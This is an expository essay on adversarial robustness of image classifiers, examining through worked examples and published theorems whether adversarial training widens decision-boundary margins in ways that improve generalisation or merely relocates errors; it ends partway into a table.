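# Adversarial Robustness and Generalisation: Whether Robust Training Reshapes Decision Boundaries or Moves the Failures

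## The question and the terms it needs

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a photograph to "cat" or "lorry", or a scanned digit to a number from 0 to 9. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which engineers fit to large collections of labelled examples, and the best of them make few mistakes on new inputs of the same kind. But someone can make an otherwise accurate network give a wrong answer by changing an image in a carefully chosen way, sometimes so slightly that a person cannot tell the two images apart. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to withstand such changes. Generalisation is its ability to do well on inputs that were not in its training data.

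Adversarial training, the main method for making networks robust, trains a network on copies of its training inputs that have been deliberately altered to cause errors. The resulting networks resist attacks that defeat ordinary ones, but how the training changes them is less settled. It may push the decision boundary between classes away from the data, in which case we would expect better behaviour on new inputs in general. Or it may push the boundary away only in the directions that training covers, so that the errors occur elsewhere.

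### Scores, boundaries and margins

For every input a classifier computes one number per class, the class score, and it predicts the class with the highest score. The input is itself a list of numbers, and so a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries: 3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest class scores tie. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, write the boundary between classes i and j as the points where the two scores are equal. (Where a third class outscores both, the tie has no effect on the prediction, which is why the definition needs the words "two highest".)

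Comparing changes to an input requires a measure of their size. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. For a small image of 3,072 numbers, each on a scale from 0 to 1, 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 are both standard limits, and each allows changes that exceed the other. Shifting all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ size of about 0.03 but an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, while shifting a single number by 0.5 gives a size of 0.5 in both norms.

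"Margin" has two meanings in this literature. The input-space margin is the distance from an input to the decision boundary, measured as the size of the smallest change, in a stated norm, that changes the predicted class. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, call this change the "shortest successful perturbation" and set the margin to zero when the classifier already misclassifies the input. The output margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong.

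A linear classifier with two inputs shows the difference. Suppose it computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the score of class A minus the score of class B, and predicts A when the result is positive. If w = (3, 4) and the input x = (1, 1) belongs to A, the output margin is 3 + 4 = 7. The boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 0.

In ℓ2, the shortest path to that line is directly opposite to w. A step of length 1 in this direction lowers the score by the length of w, √(9 + 16) = 5, so the distance is 7/5 = 1.4 and the nearest point on the line is (0.16, −0.12). In ℓ∞, the smallest change that reaches the line moves both coordinates by the same amount, each against the sign of its weight. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such a change of size ε shifts the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which here is 3 + 4 = 7. The distance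 is therefore 7/7 = 1, and the nearest point is the origin.

Doubling w to (6, 8) doubles the score to 14, but the distances remain 14/10 = 1.4 and 14/14 = 1 because the line has not moved. An output margin can therefore grow without limit and without any gain in robustness, so "the margin increased" means little until one knows which margin was measured.

If the output margin changes by at most L (the Lipschitz constant) per unit of ℓ2 change to the input, then an input with output margin q lies at least q/L from the boundary. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) builds on this guarantee. In the example, L is 5 and the distance is exactly q/L. In a deep network, the slope varies across inputs and L must be at least as large as the steepest slope, so the true distance may be far larger than q/L.

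A successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance from an input to the decision boundary, because the boundary can be no further away than a change that flips the model's answer. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses attacks this way. Paiton and colleagues say the exact distance is infeasible to calculate for deep networks. Most published distances to the boundary are therefore upper bounds, and how tight they are depends on the attack.

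### Adversarial examples

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the weakness in December 2013. They held a trained network fixed, chose a wrong class, and used an optimiser to find the smallest change to an image that made the network choose that class. On some sets of photographs, the altered images looked identical to the originals. The same altered image often fooled other networks, including those with a different design or different training images, so the weakness was not specific to one network's weights.

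Szegedy and colleagues were concerned with local generalisation. We normally assume that a network which classifies an image correctly will give the same class to every point within some small radius of it. Many older machine learning methods rest on this smoothness assumption. But they found misclassified points well inside any radius that a person would call small, close to images that the network classified correctly, and concluded that the assumption fails for deep networks.

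Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simple explanation, which the linear example illustrates. The ℓ∞ attack shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which grows with the number of coordinates. With 3,072 coordinates, an average absolute weight of 1 and an ε of 8/255, the score moves by about 96 while the picture hardly changes.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed within a perturbation budget so that the model misclassifies it, although its true class is unchanged. The budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) formally require that the change stay within the budget and that the prediction be wrong, but they assume that the true class stays the same. This assumption is usually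 safe for small budgets but false for large ones. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget above 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

### Adversarial training

Standard training looks for the model parameters θ that minimise the average loss on unmodified training inputs. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that is small when the model strongly favours the correct class y for input x. Mądry and colleagues put the worst input within the budget in the place of each training input:

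minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is an attack on the current model. The outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attack found.

For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, write it out for the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−score)): the worst-case loss is the loss after the score is reduced by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the earlier example, with w = (3, 4), x = (1, 1) and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the worst score is 7 − 3.5 = 3.5 and the loss is about 0.03. Doubling w lowers the loss to about 0.001, so training can still reduce the loss by scaling up the scores. With a budget of 1.2, which exceeds the input's ℓ∞ margin of 1, the worst score is 7 − 8.4 = −1.4 and the loss is 1.62. Doubling w now raises the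 loss to 2.86, so training must either move the boundary or, where it cannot, shrink the scores towards zero. This is the basic reason to expect adversarial training to affect the boundary.

Deep networks have no such exact answer, and the usual way to find a bad input is projected gradient descent (PGD). In one round, for an ℓ∞ budget, PGD starts from a random point inside the budget around x and computes how the loss responds to a small increase in each coordinate. It then moves every coordinate by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls any coordinate that has left the budget back to its edge (the projection).

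In the example, let the step be 0.2 and the budget 0.5, so both coordinates must stay between 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose the random start is (1.1, 0.6), where the score is 5.7. Lowering either coordinate raises the loss, so the step leads to (0.9, 0.4). The second coordinate is now out of bounds, so the projection returns it to 0.5, and the round ends at (0.9, 0.5) with a score of 4.7. Two more rounds reach (0.5, 0.5), where the score is 3.5, the lowest in the permitted square.

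In a deep network, the slope varies from point to point, and the search may stop at a point that is only locally the worst. Mądry and colleagues tested for this in 2017 by restarting the search 100,000 times around each of several images. The final losses were very close, which suggests that other gradient-based searches would rarely find a much worse point than PGD does. The fast gradient sign method, a shortcut that takes a single large step, worked less well for training. At large budgets, networks trained on its output had no resistance to PGD.

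On small photographs, with a budget of 8/255 and seven rounds of PGD per training step, Mądry and colleagues' network classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-round attack. The same kind of network reached 95.2% on unmodified images after standard training. They explained the difficulty with a drawing in which a straight line separates two groups of points but cuts through the squares showing how far the budget lets each point move. A boundary that avoids all the squares has to be more intricate, and a network needs more capacity to represent it. Their smallest networks, when trained against PGD, predicted one class for every image. Many variants have appeared since, but Feng and Paudice still describe adversarial training as the de facto approach.

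### Three senses of generalisation

Three image datasets recur in the experiments. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet contains over a million larger photographs in a thousand classes. On any of them, "the model generalises" can mean three things.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly. It is what most people mean by generalisation.

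Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. A correctly classified input survives every attack of size ε if and only if its input-space margin exceeds ε, so with a perfect attack, robust accuracy would be the share of test inputs that are correctly classified with a margin larger than the budget. Real attacks are imperfect and overestimate this share, sometimes because a defence hinders the attack without moving the boundary (gradient masking). Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to reduce this error by running four different attacks, two of them improved versions of PGD, with no settings for the user to tune. When they ran it in 2020 on more than 50 published models, robust accuracy fell by more than 10% for 13 of them.

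*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that now measures robustness with AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the ℓ∞ ranking that Bunzel (2026) analysed in *VanillaBench* has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. Robust accuracy has risen greatly from 45.8% in 2017, and the comparison if anything understates the gain, because the older model faced a weaker attack.

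The third sense is accuracy under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the training data, such as when there is a new camera, fog or a different mix of cases. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, cite a bird classifier whose training photographs mostly show water birds against water and land birds against land. A model that relies on the background does well until the birds appear against other backgrounds. The attack can also change. OODRobustBench, a benchmark on which *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) reports results, separates dataset shifts, which alter the images, from threat shifts, which introduce attacks that were absent from training.

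Success in one sense does not imply success in another. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that, across a wide range of models, accuracy under several natural shifts rises linearly with clean accuracy. ℓ∞ robustness does not follow this pattern, because models from standard training have little or none of it, however accurate they are.

### Two claims and what they predict

The first claim is that adversarial training widens margins in a way that benefits the classifier generally. Recent work by Paiton and colleagues supports this. For 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they found that the boundary was further away and flatter after adversarial training than after standard training. If the claim is right, the distance to the boundary should grow in many directions, not only the one the attack finds, and around test images as well as training images. Since a point is safe from any change shorter than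 its distance to the boundary, the benefit should also extend to changes not used in training, such as blur, noise or attacks in another norm.

The second claim is that robust training moves the failures. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that robustly trained classifiers were more likely than undefended ones to keep their answer when a change within the budget had altered the true class, a fault called excessive invariance. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) argues that such errors are unavoidable when the budget is large and the norm matches human perception badly. If this claim is right, the gains should stop close to the trained norm and budget, with matching losses in clean accuracy, in other norms, under excessive invariance, or on groups of inputs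 that are rare in the training data. Without these losses, a method that helped only against the trained threat would be narrow, but it would not have moved any failures.

Some of the most frequently reported evidence fits both claims. Both predict higher robust accuracy against the trained threat. Because robust accuracy is tied to margins, a gain measured with a reliable attack also means, almost by definition, that margins have widened somewhat in the trained norm. A fall in clean accuracy is ambiguous too. Training may have broken something useful, or the model may have given up non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class but that an attacker can reverse within the budget.

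The claims are also compatible. Suppose a linear classifier is trained on two points, (2, 1) in class A and (−2, −1) in class B. Standard training tends towards weights in the direction (2, 1), which put each point 2.24 from the boundary in ℓ2 and 1.67 in ℓ∞, so an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 1.8 succeeds. Under adversarial training with that budget, a theorem of Feng and Paudice implies that the weights tend towards the direction (1, 0), and both distances become 2. The ℓ∞ margin has widened, so the attack now fails. But the ℓ2 margin has shrunk, so an ℓ2 change of length 2.1 succeeds where it would have failed before. The new classifier also ignores the second coordinate, even on inputs whose true class depends on it.

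Something similar may hold for real networks. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) describes robust models as having larger average margins, but also more margin along the attacked directions than robustness requires. It suggests that this excess may explain their lower clean accuracy. On synthetic data, Wang and colleagues found that whether the side effect helps or hurts depends on the data. ℓ∞ perturbations improved accuracy under distribution shift when a misleading pattern was only moderately common in training. When the pattern was nearly universal, they improved it only if the genuine pattern was easier to learn than the misleading one.

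## What a large margin implies about errors on new data

Even if adversarial training widens a network's margins, the network may not make fewer errors on new data. A simple theorem links margins to test error for linear classifiers. The theorems for deep networks either concern a quantity other than the distance an attacker has to move an input, or require impossibly large training sets.

### Linear classifiers

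A linear classifier for two classes whose weight vector w has length 1 scores each input by its signed ℓ2 distance to the boundary, so the classifier's output margin equals its input-space margin. Suppose all inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin, the n training examples are independent draws from one distribution, and every training example is on the correct side of the boundary with a margin of at least γ.

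Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor proved in 1999 that the error rate of such a classifier on new examples is at most about 1/(γ²n), up to constants and logarithms. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, sharpened the logarithms. In their version, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

error rate ≤ c · [ ln(eγ²n) / (γ²n) + ln(e/δ) / n ]

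for some constant c. The number of input dimensions does not appear. This is the classical reason to like large margins: a classifier with thousands of weights can generalise from a modest sample, provided it separates the sample widely.

The proof that Larsen and Schalburg build on shows why the bound doesn't depend on the input dimension. It projects the inputs and the weight vector at random into a space of k dimensions, where k is roughly 1/γ² times a logarithm, and then rounds the projected weights at random to a nearby point of a grid. Both steps change the scores a little, but a point with a margin of γ will usually stay on the correct side. The grid has only about e^(ck) points, so the classifier is in effect chosen from a finite list. If the list is short, a classifier on it is unlikely to do well on many random examples by luck. A narrower margin requires a finer grid and a longer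 list, which makes luck a more plausible explanation for good results on those examples.

Only the ratio of the margin to the spread of the data matters. Colour images made of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1 lie within an ℓ2 distance of about 28 from a uniform mid-grey image, so a margin of 0.5, the standard ℓ2 budget, gives γ = 0.018. With 50,000 training images, the first term of the bound is 0.23c, and doubling the margin lowers it to 0.08c. Even in the most favourable case, the margins used in robustness research are therefore small compared with those needed for the theorem to give a low error bound.

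The bound also extends to classifiers that leave some training points inside the margin, by adding the share of such points. Grønlund and colleagues showed in 2020 that some distributions make the error nearly as high as these bounds allow, and Larsen and Schalburg closed the remaining gap between the two. These results concern the worst distribution, so a classifier with a tiny margin may still generalise well on a particular dataset.

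### Deep networks and the normalised output margin

In a deep network the two kinds of margin come apart, and the best-known bound uses the output margin. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every γ > 0 and every choice of weights,

error rate ≤ (share of training inputs with output margin at most γ) + Õ( ‖X‖₂ · R · ln W / (γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) )

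The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithms, and W is the size of the widest layer. ‖X‖₂ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of all training inputs. If each input has length B, this is B√n, and the main term shrinks like B·R/(γ√n). The remaining quantity, R, is the spectral complexity of the network:

R = ( ρ₁‖A₁‖ · ρ₂‖A₂‖ · … · ρ_L‖A_L‖ ) × ( Σᵢ ( ‖Aᵢᵀ − Mᵢᵀ‖₂,₁ / ‖Aᵢ‖ )^(2/3) )^(3/2)

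Here Aᵢ is the weight matrix of layer i, and ‖Aᵢ‖ is its spectral norm, the most by which it can stretch any vector. The number ρᵢ is the most by which the fixed nonlinear step after that layer can stretch a difference between two vectors. The first factor is therefore an upper limit on how fast the scores can change as the input changes, which makes it a valid Lipschitz constant. The second factor is a correction that grows with the number of layers and with the distance of each layer's weights from a fixed reference matrix Mᵢ, which can simply be zero. (The norm ‖·‖₂,₁ adds up the lengths of the columns.)

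In words, test error is low if most training inputs have an output margin that is large relative to the network's sensitivity. The division by R is essential because doubling the last layer's weights doubles every output margin. It also doubles R, so the ratio stays the same. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) also notes that, without normalisation, rescaling the weights could make the bound arbitrarily low.

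Dividing the output margin by the product of the layers' spectral norms gives only a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, as with any Lipschitz constant. The bound is often poor because the product is accurate only when every layer stretches the same direction as far as it can. Suppose a network has two linear layers. The first multiplies x₁ by 10 and leaves x₂ alone, and the second adds the first of these outputs to 10 times the other. The score is 10x₁ + 10x₂, which has a slope of 14.1, but the product of the spectral norms is about 100. An input with a score of 14.1 is therefore exactly 1 from the boundary, while its normalised margin is only 0.14. Training could push the boundary away from the data without improving the quantity in the theorem. It can also improve the bound while the nearest adversarial example stays where it was.

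Bartlett and colleagues tested the idea on AlexNet, an early image network, which they trained on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and again with random ones. A network can memorise random labels but cannot generalise from them. The raw output margins looked similar in the two cases, but after division by the spectral complexity R, the margins under random labels were clearly smaller. In another of their tests, adding uniform noise of scale 0.15 to images flipped 5.86% of the predictions for the 100 images with the lowest margins and 0.04% for images with high margins. Within one network, then, output margins give some indication of how easily noise changes a prediction. Comparing different networks is harder, because R differs between them.

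### Dividing the input space into cells

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, took a route that does use the input-space margin and allows a boundary of any shape. Divide the space of labelled examples into K cells before seeing any data. A learning algorithm is (K, ε)-robust if, whenever a new example falls into the same cell as a training example, the classifier's losses on the two differ by at most ε. For such an algorithm, with probability at least 1 − δ,

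| expected loss − training loss | ≤ ε + M · √( (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n )

where M is the largest possible loss. The two terms correspond to two steps of the proof. If the training set contained exactly the right share of examples from each cell, the average losses could differ by at most ε, because a new example would behave like its neighbours in the cell. Real samples do not have exactly the right shares, and the square root limits the total mismatch.

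A classifier with a margin satisfies this definition. Suppose every training input is at least γ from the decision boundary, and we divide the input space into cells no wider than γ, then split each cell by true class. Any new example that shares a cell with a training example gets the same prediction and has the same true class, so the classifier is right on both or wrong on both, and ε is 0. If only some of the training inputs have that margin, the bound grows by the share that do not. This seems to be what the first claim about adversarial training needs, since pushing the boundary away from the training data would then force the test error towards the training error.

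The problem with this bound is the size of K, the number of cells. For an ℓ∞ margin of 8/255 on images of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, a grid of sufficiently small cells has 32 intervals along each coordinate. With two classes, that gives 2 × 32^3072 cells, or about 10^4624. The bound limits the error rate only if it is below 1, which requires n to exceed 1.39 times K. With 50,000 training images, K must therefore be below about 36,000. Even with only two intervals per coordinate, a grid within that limit could have at most 14 coordinates.

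Xu and Mannor suspected that a partition adapted to the data would help. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2022) does something similar. It replaces K, the number of cells in the partition, with the number of cells that the training data occupy, multiplied by the logarithm of K. This can greatly improve the bound when the data gather in a few cells, and the paper reports near-exponential gains on real datasets. For the pixel grid, however, the bound is still too loose to be useful. The logarithm of the grid's 10^4624 cells is over 10,000, and with 50,000 images the bound exceeds 1 even if every image falls into the same cell. A useful bound needs a much coarser description of images than their pixels, and an ℓ∞ margin in pixel space does not provide one.

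Xu and Mannor also proved that an algorithm generalises if and only if it is "weakly robust", a condition that compares the average loss on the training set with the average loss on most other samples of the same size. This condition does not involve distances between inputs, so the theorem does not require wide margins and is compatible with an accurate network whose boundary runs very close to its data. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) likewise notes that a model can generalise well even if the algorithm that produced it is not robust in the original sense.

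### Margins as predictors

A bound that is too loose to give a useful number can still rank networks correctly. Several groups have tested this by training many networks and checking which measurements correlate with the generalisation gap, the difference between training accuracy and test accuracy.

Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, trained 216 plain convolutional networks and 216 residual networks on CIFAR-10, and 324 residual networks on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes. The networks differed in width, weight decay, normalisation, data augmentation and other settings, and some of the plain ones were trained with 20% false labels. For each correctly classified training image, the researchers estimated the distance to the boundary by dividing the difference between the top two scores by the slope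 of that difference. They did this at the input and at three hidden layers, where the "distance" is the change to the layer's internal representation that would produce a tie. They divided these distances by the spread of the representations, summarised each layer's margins with five statistics such as the median and quartiles, and fitted a linear regression to the logarithms of the 20 numbers.

The table gives the share of the variation in the generalisation gap that each regression explained (adjusted R², where 1 is a perfect fit).

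| Margins in the regression | Plain networks, CIFAR-10 | Residual networks, CIFAR-10 | Residual networks, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers, including the input | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Best single layer | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Output margin over spectral complexity | 0.73 | – | – |
| Input only, an earlier slope-based estimate | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

Margins predict generalisation, but the input margins that adversarial training targets are mostly poor predictors. On networks left out of the fit, the regression that used only input margins predicted the generalisation gap worse than guessing the average did. In one comparison, a network with 85.1% test accuracy had larger hidden margins but slightly smaller input margins than a network with 55.2%.

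In *Input margins can predict generalization too*, Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) studied 550 networks from a 2020 competition on predicting generalisation, all with near-zero training loss. Ordinary input-space margins were not predictive on most of the eight tasks. The researchers then searched for the boundary only along the directions in which the training images vary most, using between three and eight of them. These constrained margins predicted generalisation well, and generally better than hidden margins did. They explain that almost any image has a nearby boundary in some direction, but usually one in which real images hardly ever differ. For example, they cite earlier work noting that an attacker can change the pixels in the black border of an MNIST digit, even though those pixels never vary in new digits.

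If adversarial training moves the boundary only in directions that natural images avoid, it can greatly widen the measured margin without changing clean accuracy. Attempts to widen margins on purpose have had mixed results. Mouton and colleagues report that Elsayed and colleagues' 2018 training method produced measurably larger margins but no significant gain in test accuracy. Jiang and colleagues, however, cite 2016 work by Sokolic and colleagues in which maximising an approximate input margin did help. In 2024, *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* reported that techniques for maximising input and hidden margins had not improved generalisation, and proposed constrained margins as a better target.

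A high correlation may also mean little if one training setting drives both quantities. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, designed a larger comparison to address this problem. They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of photographed house numbers, varying seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, weight decay, width and optimiser. They computed Kendall's rank correlation for each of 40 measures. This correlation is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of networks and −1 when they disagree on every pair. They also computed it separately among networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the results. The second score is stricter, since a measure that tracked depth perfectly but was otherwise random would get 0.36 on the first and only 0.11 on the second.

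Measures of sharpness, which record how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly, did best. A bound based on the product of spectral norms, much like that of Bartlett and colleagues, had a very strong negative correlation with generalisation, so networks with lower values of the bound tended to generalise worse. That seems to clash with the 0.73 in the table. The results probably differ because the earlier study fitted a regression to five statistics of the normalised margins, which allowed the sign and weight of each to be fitted to the data, whereas the later study used the bound unchanged.

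Even the better measures are unreliable. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 of them over many pairs of training conditions and found that each had at least one condition in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. *Position* (2025) still describes many generalisation measures for deep learning as fragile.

More recently, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, used a count instead of a distance. They draw a straight line between two random training images, run the network on points along it, and count the regions, or stretches where the prediction stays the same. A line that passes from "cat" to "frog" to "cat" has three. Networks with fewer regions on average had smaller generalisation gaps. Across three learning rates, three batch sizes and three strengths of weight decay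 on CIFAR-10, the correlation between region count and gap was 0.98 within each of three architectures and 0.93 when they pooled them. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.97 for nine architectures on ImageNet, and it also held when they counted regions on planes and higher-dimensional slices instead of lines. The average output margin had a low correlation with the gap.

These numbers are striking, but there are reasons for caution. Only three settings varied, so the learning rate could be changing both the region count and the gap, a problem the 2019 comparison was designed to control for. The correlation also develops late in training. For one network it was −0.53 after 20 passes through the training data and reached 0.98 only after 100. Finally, a region count doesn't measure the margin. A line that crosses the boundary once has two regions whether the crossing is halfway along or right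 next to one of the images, so a network can have a simple boundary and still be easy to attack.

### Errors in noise and the distance to the boundary

The evidence so far concerns new images. A more modest kind of new input is an old image with random noise, and here the link with the margin is much tighter. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a flat boundary at ℓ2 distance d from an image. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can cause an error, and that component is itself Gaussian with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of dimensions. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t, the error rate is μ = Φ(−d/σ), and hence

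d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Let σ be 0.1 and the error rate in noise be 1%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the boundary is about 0.23 away. The typical length of the noise is σ times the square root of the number of dimensions, which for 3,072 dimensions is 0.1 × 55.4, or about 5.5. A classifier that is correct under 99% of random changes of length 5.5 therefore fails under a chosen change about 24 times shorter. In three dimensions, the typical noise would have a length of only 0.17, less than the distance to the boundary. On this view, small adversarial examples follow from an ordinary error rate in noise and a large number of dimensions, and do not require a strange boundary.

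Real boundaries curve, so Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for error sets of any shape. Let E be the set of errors, and let μ be the probability that a noisy copy of the image falls in E. If μ is below one half, the median distance from the *noisy copies* to the nearest point of E is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), with equality when E has a flat boundary. If μ is one half or more, the median distance is zero.

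The theorem does not bound the distance from the clean image to the nearest error. Suppose the errors are all the points more than 5.71 from the clean image. With σ = 0.1 in 3,072 dimensions, about 1% of noisy copies land among them, as before. The clean image would be very robust, since the nearest error is 5.71 away. But a typical noisy copy is already 5.54 from the clean image, so it is only 0.17 from an error, which is within the limit of 0.23. Conversely, a small pocket of errors very near the clean image can have almost no probability under the noise, so a low error rate in noise does not show that the boundary is far away.

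The theorem rules out a network that is robust around noisy images but still errs often in noise. At σ = 0.1, if the median noisy copy is more than 0.5 from the nearest error, the error rate must be below one in three million.

Ford and colleagues tested whether the flat formula describes distances from clean images in practice. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and compared it with the shortest successful change found by PGD. Most images lay close to the line for a flat boundary. Adversarial training and training on noisy images both increased the two quantities on average, but training on noisy images raised the noise level more. The adversarially trained network departed from the line the most, with boundaries further away than its errors in noise would suggest. These results give some support to the first claim, because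 adversarial training also reduced errors under random noise that the network had not been trained on.

The one clear exception was Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network, which withstood small adversarial changes better than an undefended network but handled noise no better, because its boundary was far from flat. Several defences that only masked gradients did not improve robustness to noise either. Ford and colleagues therefore recommend testing with noise as an easy check on claims of robustness, though the MNIST network would have failed this check despite its real gain in adversarial robustness.

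### From a measured margin to a prediction

A proven lower bound on an image's margin rules out any successful attack smaller than that bound in the same norm. A successful attack gives only an upper bound, which can show that a network is fragile but not that it is safe.

If the boundary is also roughly flat around the image, we can use the margin to estimate the error rate under Gaussian noise. When the boundary is 0.5 away, noise with σ = 0.1 should almost never cause an error, while noise with σ = 0.4 should cause one about 11% of the time. This estimate applies only to noisy copies of that image. Fog, a new camera or a different photograph of the same object changes the input in other ways, and by much more than 0.5.

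The step from margins to accuracy on new images is the weakest. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had wider ℓ∞ margins than its standard counterpart but made more than twice as many errors on unmodified test images. Wider input-space margins therefore don't always mean better clean accuracy when training methods differ, even if they do among networks that differ only in batch size or depth. The two comparisons by Jiang and colleagues and the main experiments by Li and colleagues did not include adversarial training among the settings they varied, so their correlations are a poor guide to its effects.

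The directions that matter most for the first claim are those along which natural images differ. Wider margins around training images also don't guarantee wider margins around test images. Ford and colleagues cite 2018 work by Schmidt and colleagues in which robustness on the training set did not carry over to the test set.

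## Proofs of where adversarial training places the boundary

In simple models, mathematicians can calculate exactly where training puts the decision boundary, with and without an attack. Their proofs leave out much of what happens in a deep network, but they isolate the effect of the attack, which correlations between trained networks cannot do.

### Linear models without an attack

If one straight boundary separates the training data, infinitely many usually do. Scaling up the weight vector of any of them drives the logistic loss towards zero, so the boundary that training finds depends on the algorithm. Researchers call an algorithm's tendency towards particular boundaries its implicit bias.

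Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. They proved that after t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

where ŵ points in the direction with the largest possible ℓ2 margin and ρ(t) grows much more slowly than ln t. The weights therefore grow without limit, but their direction settles on the maximum-margin one, whatever the starting point.

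This happens because the loss makes each training example contribute to a step in proportion to roughly e^(−score). If two examples have scores of 10 and 12, the first counts about 7 times as much as the second. Doubling the weights turns the scores into 20 and 24, and the first then counts about 55 times as much. As the weights keep growing, eventually only the examples closest to the boundary matter. The weights become a combination of those examples, which is the condition that defines the maximum-margin boundary.

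Standard training of a linear model thus already maximises a margin, though slowly. The loss falls like 1/t, while the margin approaches its maximum only like 1/ln t. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) extended the result to linear networks of any depth and found that it fails for loss functions that decay too slowly. The proofs also require linearly separable data.

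### Linear models under attack

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) show in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that perturbing every training input with an ℓ2 attack before each step leads to the same boundary as standard training, provided the attack budget c is below the largest achievable ℓ2 margin. The attack lowers every score by c times the length of the weight vector w, so it penalises all directions equally. It does speed up training. If the budget approaches the maximum margin as the number of steps T grows, the error in the boundary's direction shrinks roughly like 1/√T, compared with 1/ln T for standard training.

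Other norms move the boundary. Under an ℓ∞ attack of size c the loss becomes

Σ ln(1 + exp(−y w·x + c‖w‖₁))

where y is +1 or −1 according to the class and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Gradient descent then tends to the direction w of length 1 that makes the smallest value of y w·x − c‖w‖₁ as large as possible. Geometrically, we draw a box reaching c in every coordinate around each training input, and look for the boundary with the largest ℓ2 distance from the boxes. Li and colleagues proved this for very small steps, and Feng and Paudice proved it for steps of any constant size.

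Feng and Paudice use a dataset of two points, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labelled +1, with c = 1/4. Without an attack, the best direction is (2, 1)/√5. The first point is closer to the boundary, and its margins, calculated from the definitions, are 1.25/√5 = 0.559 in ℓ2 distance and 1.25/3 = 0.417 in ℓ∞ distance.

If both weights are positive, the first point's worst score under the attack is w₁/2 + w₂/4 − (w₁ + w₂)/4 = w₁/4. The second weight cancels because the attack subtracts exactly what that weight adds. The best direction is now (1, 0), and both points lie 0.5 from the boundary in both norms.

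The same calculation gives the results for a smaller budget and for two other optimisers.

| Training method | Direction of w | Smallest ℓ2 margin | Smallest ℓ∞ margin |
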